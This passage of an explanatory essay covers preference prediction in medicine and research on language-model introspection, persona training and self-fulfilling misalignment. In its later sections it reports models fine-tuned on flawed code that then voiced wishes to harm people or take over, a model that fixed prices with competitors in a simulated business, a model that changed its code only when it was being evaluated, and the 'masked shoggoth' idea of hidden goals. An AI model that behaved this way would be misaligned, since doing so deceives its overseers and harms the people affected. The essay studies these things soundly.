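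Wants are harder to test when an experience would change what the person cares about. Bloom and Paul (2022), in *Uncomfortable Decisions*, imagine someone who could become a dentist or a pianist. An AI predicts, from data about similar people, that she would rate her happiness at +4 as a dentist and +2 as a pianist. In either career, she would be glad she had not chosen the other. Paul argues that she cannot tell from the higher rating whether becoming a dentist would satisfy her current preferences or just replace them.

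Bloom and Paul disagree about how much this matters. Paul thinks people want a big choice to extend who they already are, which requires them to imagine the lives on offer. Bloom thinks people would be comfortable relying on the data, as long as they trusted it and made the final choice themselves. He grants that choosing changes what people like, but says this also happens when they pick between two identical cookies. Both agree that only research can settle which kind of decision people prefer.

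The pianist's love of her work would fail a version of the opposite-forecast test, because she wouldn't have it if she had trained as a dentist. Few people would conclude that the love isn't really hers, which is another reason not to use that test to decide whether a want is one's own.

For Mara, the difficulty would be that two forecasts are both accurate. Perhaps nine in ten people like her who move abroad are glad they went, and nine in ten who stay are glad they stayed. She can't learn what she wants now from either figure, but she may still have a view about whether she would rather become the person who moved or the one who stayed. She might want to become comfortable in two languages, even though she doesn't yet want to live abroad. This is a want about her future wants, and she can consult it before she decides.

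### Speaking for a patient who cannot answer

When patients can no longer make decisions, someone else usually has to decide for them. The usual standard is substituted judgement, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides into a factual question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had been able to. The claim is that others ought to do what she would have decided.

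Relatives often wrongly predict what a patient would want. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found errors in about a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* rates relatives' accuracy as no better than chance, which seems too low if they are right two times in three on yes-or-no questions.

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the idea of using a statistical model to predict what an incapacitated patient would choose goes back to 2007. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a model, the *patient preference predictor*, in 2014. It would draw on large surveys of people's circumstances, values and choices in imagined medical situations, and use the answers of people like the patient to estimate her choice.

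Critics replied that this threatens the patient's autonomy even if the estimates are accurate. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, the objection is that a treatment decision should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with her age or race. Earp and colleagues designed their personalised version, the P4, to meet this objection.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the personalised version is unnecessary if a patient wrote plainly about life support, since her family can presumably read what she wrote, and unhelpful if she didn't, since a model of her writing then has little evidence to use. Earp and colleagues partly answer this by noting that a model can search far more material than any relative could remember, and that some patients have no relatives to ask. They imagine a program that cites a 1990 email in which a man named John says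 he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. Others could then check the email and judge how much it should count.

The first results are modest. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used what a hospital record would probably contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the best reached 70.6 per cent accuracy. Earp and colleagues point out that the developers include Starke and Jox, who had earlier criticised the P4.

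This result is promising, but it covers only one question, and it is hard to judge without knowing how often always guessing the more common answer would be right. Patients' own inconsistency may also limit how accurate any predictor can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. If 30 in 100 people reversed a yes-or-no answer, even a perfect record of their earlier answers would match only 70 of the later ones.

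Language models may need more than a few examples of someone's choices to predict their other choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave them 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, and found little or no systematic improvement in predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached about 82 per cent accuracy when people had to choose, and 76 per cent when they could remain undecided. The P4 might do better than the language models because it would be trained on personal data, not just shown examples. The study also concerned the treatment of strangers, and people may think differently about their own treatment.

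Medical records can mislead a program that predicts patients' preferences. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that these records reflect the perspective of institutions and often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust. A program might therefore predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation. Even if the prediction is correct, her want may come from a fear that doctors would give up on her too soon. If she learned this, she might still consider the want her own, since the fear may be reasonable, but she might choose differently in a hospital she trusted.

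An incapacitated patient is in almost the opposite position to Mara. The patient never hears the forecast, so her want cannot come from it, but she can no longer approve of that want, defend it or reconsider its history. Her doctors also cannot always check the prediction later. Earp and colleagues point out that even a patient who recovers may answer differently than she would have before, because the illness may have changed her. They propose testing predictors on healthy people who answer questions about imagined illnesses, and on patients who answer shortly before they lose capacity.

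A prediction also has to be about the right kind of want. Suppose a man has accepted every treatment offered because he panics in hospitals, but has told his daughter for years that he thinks clinging to life is undignified. A model trained on his choices would predict that he would accept the next one too, and it would probably be right. In Watson's terms, it would be predicting what he desires rather than what he values. If doctors are supposed to respect his autonomy, they have good reason to consider what he told his daughter.

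If patients were given a living will drafted from predictions of their answers, their own answers about resuscitation might shift towards the draft, as viewers' ratings of television programmes shifted towards predicted ratings. Clinics could ask patients to write down their answers before seeing the draft. A patient who changed her answer from "no" to "yes" after reading the prediction could then at least discuss the reason with her doctor.

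## Language models: what they can report, and whether they play a predicted character

Mara is separate from the program that predicts her. In a language model, the chooser and the predictor may be the same, because the system that answers questions and makes choices is itself a text predictor. Companies build these systems in two stages. In *pre-training*, a neural network learns from an enormous collection of books, articles, computer code and online conversations to predict how a text continues. In *post-training*, the developers train it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and reinforce the Assistant's replies when they are helpful and accurate. Anyone who chats with the finished product is reading the network's continuation of such a dialogue.

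Suppose you ask a language model which of two flats it would choose, and it says it prefers the quieter one. The answer may correctly report something in the network that leads it to choose quiet flats, or the network may only have predicted that a thoughtful assistant would say this. Some researchers have tested how accurate such reports are, and others have asked whose preferences they describe.

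### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

A model's training text contains many descriptions of AI systems, so a model can make true statements about itself without introspecting. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) therefore compared what a model can predict about itself with what a second model can predict about it. They count a model's correct report about itself as introspection only if a stronger model with access to the same training data would not give that report.

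They asked a model about its hypothetical behaviour, such as whether it would give an odd or an even number if asked to continue the series 1, 4, 6. They checked the prediction by asking it to continue the series in a separate conversation. Other questions were about the second letter of its reply, or whether it would recommend the option that made more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

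At first, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on 30,000 questions about their own behaviour with the correct answers. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The table shows how often each model was right on kinds of task that neither had seen in this training.

| Whose behaviour | Predicted by the model itself | Predicted by the other model |
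|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model was better at predicting itself, so one model's greater ability doesn't fully explain the result. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different company's model, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. So the predictions had at least partly changed with the behaviour, whereas a person's self-image can stay out of date for years.

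Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may do this by *self-simulation*. If someone asks for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it may internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models failed at questions about longer replies, such as what they would name the main character of a story, since a network can't compute a whole story before it outputs its first word. Mara could do something similar by imagining the phone call to Lisbon and noticing what she says, which might tell her what she would do but not why.

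The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to pressure, which would be more useful to know than the second letter of a reply. After training, Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" 74.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5 per cent of the time.

### A stricter definition

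*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to tests of this kind. When two models are trained on different data, one may predict itself better than the other can because of their differences, not because it introspects. Similarly, two cooks from different countries might each guess how much salt they would add to a soup by choosing the amount that seems normal. Each would predict her own choice better than the other cook could, although neither had looked inward. Training on the other cook's recipes would reduce this advantage but might not remove it. A fairer test would compare two very similar models, like two cooks from the same kitchen.

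In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They are responding to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, whose looser definition counts an accurate description of an internal state as introspection if the state helped to cause it. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She reads it and correctly says that she has a fever. Her fever caused her report, but she has not introspected, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

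Their experiment used a different kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They had four models write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game) and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. A model that had just written a sentence was no better at judging the temperature used than another model shown the same sentence, and none of them did better than chance.

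Oddly, this definition makes whether someone introspects depend on the methods available to other people. A cheap and accurate brain scanner could stop our knowledge of our own hunger from being introspective without changing anything in us. Song and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't match every intuition, but say they want it to pick out what is useful in practice. They seem right about what is useful. If Mara's account of what she wants only repeats what the program could work out from her messages, there is little reason to ask her as well.

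They also accept that Binder's experiments provide some evidence of privileged access in larger models after fine-tuning. The dispute is therefore partly about how far the result extends beyond the short answers to simple questions that it covers so far.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Someone can predict her own choice correctly without knowing how much weight she gave each consideration. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether language models can report these weights, using a method close to the one Morris and colleagues used with people choosing homes. Researchers have an advantage with language models because they can give the models new preferences and so know in advance what the reports should be.

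The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, most with familiar names. Macbeth always chose between two flats and Thor between two refrigerators, and each character's options always differed on the same five attributes. Each character was given five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. If Macbeth had a weight of −80 for ceiling height and 30 for floor area, he would usually take a small flat with low ceilings over a larger one with high ceilings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never included the weights.

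The models then made new choices for each character, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the models gave each attribute. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how much each attribute counted. The models couldn't look back at their earlier choices, and they couldn't have worked out by common sense that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights estimated from the models' choices.

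| State of the model when it gave the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After it learned the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After it also practised reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the models had practised with half of the characters and then reported on the other half. Practice also raised the correlation for new characters whose preferences had not been trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. Plunkett and colleagues note that this is close to the 0.80 that Morris found for people. But the comparison is rough, since the models had practised on correct answers and Morris's participants had not.

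Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show that the models introspected. Fine-tuning that made a model choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have made it more likely to answer "−80" when asked about them. The model would then be retrieving a stored fact about itself rather than examining how it chooses. Similarly, a person may correctly say "I'm not a morning person" because she has long thought so, without checking how she feels this morning. One could test for this by altering the weights directly inside the network, without further training, and seeing whether the reports changed too.

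As with Mara, even a perfectly accurate report would leave out where the weights came from. In this experiment they came from a random number generator. A reader could not tell that from a report of "−80 for ceiling height", and the models were not asked about it.

### Putting a concept in and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to test introspection more directly by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about the change. He used Claude, made by his employer Anthropic, and changed its *activations*, the numbers that pass through a network's layers while it processes text. To find a pattern for writing in capitals, he recorded Claude's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison prompt. He then added the difference to Claude's activations while asking whether it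 detected an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately answered that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

The speed of the answer matters because the model had not yet written anything from which it could infer the concept. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and does not come from reading the model's own output. The network must also somehow represent the fact that it is in that state. If the injected pattern for "love" just pushes a model to finish the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", the sentence is true, but the model did not recognise anything before it wrote the word. Lindsey thinks that answering a yes-or-no question about injected thoughts requires this extra step, although he does not claim to have shown directly that the network contains such a representation.

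Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models he tested, but they detected and named the concept in only about 20 per cent of trials, even when he used the most suitable layer and strength.

Another of his experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies, in which people defended photographs they had not chosen. The researchers wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. By default, the model said the word was an accident. When they also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model said it had meant the word. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state and not only on the written conversation, so it had some basis for telling its own output from a word someone else inserted. But the researchers could mislead it by altering that state, much as a forecast could mislead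 Mara by changing what she feels inclined to do.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. Neither model claimed to detect a concept when none was injected, in 30 trials of Qwen and 50 of Llama. At the best layer for detection, Qwen detected an injection in 54 per cent of its usable answers and Llama in 32 per cent. They named the concept correctly much less often, about 14 per cent of the time for Qwen and 13 per cent for Llama, even at the best layer for naming.

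When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Other wrong answers were also mostly common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partly recognised the concepts, their wrong answers would probably have been related to them, such as "ocean" for "river". Wrong answers also came early, about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came later. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its answer, the model detected injections about as often, but at many layers it named the concept much less often. So the model may often have named the right concept because the injected pattern gradually pushed it to talk about that concept, not because it recognised the concept at the start.

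Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models seem able to introspect, because they can detect that something is unusual. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may sense that something has affected them and then make up a plausible story about it. Mara might likewise notice on Monday evening that her feelings about Lisbon have changed, and then give whatever reason comes to mind first.

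However, the models also gave strange answers under injection. In one of the settings that favoured genuine detection, Qwen claimed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as if it had hands. It also answered yes in 16.3 per cent of its coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so a general tendency to say yes does not fully explain its claims of detection. But at many other layers, the models said yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about themselves.

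Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even the detection is introspection in a strong sense. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open models often called these injections too, even after the researchers had told them to distinguish the two. The models may therefore detect only that their state is unusual, not that someone has tampered with it. (Singh and colleagues had no access to the models that Lindsey used.)

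They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input text did as well as the models. When the researchers broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label. The models may therefore have been classifying the text without any access to their own states.

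Singh and colleagues think introspection requires a network to represent its states as its own. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too high would be accurate but understand nothing about itself. This requirement seems too demanding if we only want to know whether to trust a report, since a smoke alarm is useful without understanding smoke. It is more reasonable if we want to know whether a model can reflect on a preference and decide whether to keep it, because doing so requires representing the preference as its own.

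A further experiment tested control of activations instead of detection. Lindsey had found that when he told models to think about a word such as "aquariums" while writing an unrelated sentence, the pattern for that word became stronger in their activations, but his instruction had named the word. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) had models repeat a fixed sentence 50 times and scored each repetition by how positive their activations were. The models saw each score but did not know what it measured. In a typical set of results, their activations became more positive whether the score rewarded that, rewarded the opposite or was random. Across four models and three sets of sentences, any real control was small and inconsistent.

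Nearly all the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Lindsey found that the most capable ones did best, so later models may do better. Only Plunkett's test measures how well models report the weights that determine a choice between options, and those weights belonged to the characters Macbeth and Thor.

### The assistant as a character

When GPT-4o reports Macbeth's weights, it accurately describes what drives its own choices, but it does so in the role of Macbeth. Many researchers think a model is also playing a character when it answers as itself. Shanahan and colleagues gave an early version of this view in 2023, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah develop it in detail in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They say that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, because predicting a speech or a novel requires some model of the speaker's or the characters' beliefs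 and goals. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant.

On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. In some well-known experiments, researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, and it then also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The two seem unrelated, but someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. Suppose, to simplify, that the network gives a probability of 0.9 to the Assistant's being honest and 0.1 to its being a saboteur. An honest assistant would insert such a flaw 2 per cent of the time and a saboteur 60 per cent of the time. After one example of a flaw,

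$$P(\text{saboteur} \mid \text{flaw}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.77$$

If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps as teaching material, both kinds of assistant would probably have supplied it, so the example would not be evidence of sabotage and the probability would stay at 0.1. Experiments support this. When researchers changed the prompts to ask openly for insecure code, the same training no longer made the model malicious in general. The network's character seems to change as if training were a calculation of this kind, though it isn't literally one. Prelec and Bodner's Nadia similarly infers from her gifts to charity that she is generous.

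Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the networks. Research on GPT-4o found a pattern of activity that strengthens or weakens such malicious behaviour, and the same pattern appears when the network processes quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* likewise describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may be better at finding patterns from pre-training than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

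Models also make mistakes that no ordinary character would make. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one Claude model agreed in its private reasoning, then answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues explain this as poor acting, like that of an actor given contradictory stage directions. That is plausible here, but if we can explain any strange behaviour as poor acting, little could count against the view that models play a character. They do accept that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against it, as if a novelist had hidden a coded message in the numbers her characters mention.

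Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system that has goals, and describe two extreme possibilities. In one, the network runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. In the other, the network is a "masked shoggoth", a monster with its own goals that plays the Assistant only to further them. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.6 was running a simulated business and fixed prices with competitors after researchers told it to maximise profits. We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the Assistant was reasoning as a ruthless manager would, or whether training had produced a drive for success that doesn't belong to any character.

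This makes it hard to learn what a model wants by asking it. Claude once told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A shopkeeper could reasonably say this, but it was false of a computer program. Developers could train the Assistant to deny having feelings, but Marks and colleagues expect that the network might then portray a character who has feelings and hides them. In either case, what the Assistant said about its feelings would mostly reflect how its developers had shaped the character.

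### When training text describes AI systems

If the Assistant is a character based on the training text, what people write about AI may affect how it behaves. A model trained on many stories about AI systems betraying people might predict that the Assistant will do the same, and therefore produce that behaviour. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend.

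Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call their experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* the first controlled study of this idea. They pre-trained several language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied how much of the training text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models' behaviour notably more misaligned. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

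Tice and colleagues gave different descriptions of AI to models that were otherwise alike, and the models' behaviour depended on the descriptions. No such comparison was possible for Mara, since there was no second Mara to show the opposite forecast. Mara was also already an adult when she read her forecast, whereas pre-training first forms a model's dispositions, so the experiment is closer to raising identical twins on different stories. The descriptions can't have been tracking the models' dispositions, because the models had none before training.

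The documents may also have worked by example. A story in which an AI system tells the truth under pressure implies that such systems are honest, but it also shows how to be honest, and a model might copy it. A 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe better separates the effect of describing a behaviour from the effect of demonstrating it. The researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", without any examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German. In a later experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that it adds certain notes to its computer code only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added the notes when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

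In both cases, a statement about a model's behaviour caused the behaviour it described, and in the second the statement named the model. This is a clear case of acting out a prediction. It is harder to say whether the model came to prefer German, because speaking German may reflect what Pangolin wants no more than an actor's accent reflects what the actor wants. Tice's scores concern behaviour that matters more, but they don't measure wants either.

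Anthropic uses this effect. It has trained models on stories about admirable AI systems, and Marks and colleagues suggest that the document describing Claude's intended character helps create that character. Anthropic intends the document as a plan, though readers could take it as a forecast.

### Whether its preference is more than a prediction

In Anscombe's example, a shopper buys what is on his list while a detective writes down what he buys. A language model's predictions in pre-training are like the detective's list, because the text already exists and a prediction that differs from it is wrong. When the same network answers a user, its predictions determine the Assistant's reply, as the shopper's list determines what he buys. The calculation may be much the same in both cases, but when the network is answering, there is no existing reply that could prove its predictions wrong.

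This supports the view that the distinction disappears. If the network represents the Assistant as preferring quiet flats, and this leads it to choose quiet flats, then it has a preference, on the definition used for Mara. Asking whether the network *really* wants quiet flats would then be like asking whether Shakespeare wanted the Scottish crown. The comparison is imperfect, because Shakespeare had wants of his own when he wrote *Macbeth*, and Velleman's improvising actor has real feelings to draw on, while on the operating-system view the Assistant's preferences are the only ones in the system.

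Even if choosing consists of predicting, the network's prediction of the Assistant's next word differs from the forecast it gives when someone asks what it would do. Before fine-tuning, Binder's models forecast their own behaviour about as badly as someone who always guesses the most common answer, although the same networks produced that behaviour. A model can therefore be wrong about what it will choose, and its stated forecast is not its preference, just as Mara's self-image is not her preference.

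A researcher could also test whether a model's choice depends on forecasts that it reads. If the model usually picks the quieter of two flats, the researcher could tell it before it chooses, in some fresh conversations, that assistants like it nearly always choose the larger flat, and in others that they nearly always choose the quieter one. Unlike with Mara, the researcher could repeat this test as often as they like if the model has no memory of earlier conversations, because each forecast would be the first it had read. If its choices followed the forecasts, it had no firm preference for quiet. If they changed only when the researcher changed facts about the flats, such as the street noise, it would have something that works like a firm preference.

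Supporters of the character view could rightly reply that a steady preference is what one would predict of a steady character. The test can show that the Assistant has a preference of its own, but not whether the network has another one underneath. Researchers could look for one by having Macbeth, Thor and the Assistant all choose between the same flats, whereas in Plunkett's experiment each character chose between different things. If all three leaned towards something that nothing in their characters explained, the leaning would belong to the network, though it might only be a habit, such as picking the first option on the page. We would have better evidence of a want if the network pursued the same outcome by different means in different roles, and found a new way when researchers blocked the old one.

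If researchers found such a want, the distinction would apply to the model much as it does to Mara. The network would have its own preference and a separate prediction of what the Assistant prefers, and it could act on either. If it acted on the prediction without sharing that preference, it would be complying. If researchers found no such want, that would favour the operating-system view, though it would not rule out a want that the tests missed.

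The tests philosophers use for people help less with language models, because most of them rely on what a person would say after reflection. A model can approve of a preference and defend it with good reasons, but the same network can defend the opposite preference equally well when writing as another character. People can also defend choices they never made, as the choice-blindness experiments show, but they can't usually defend whatever preference they are asked to.

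A user can test whether an assistant will favour quiet flats without settling whether it plays a predicted character. She can ask how much weight it gives to noise, then have it choose between a different pair of flats in each of fifty separate conversations. If its choices match its answer, it reported that weight accurately, even if a thoughtful assistant would be expected to give the same answer.
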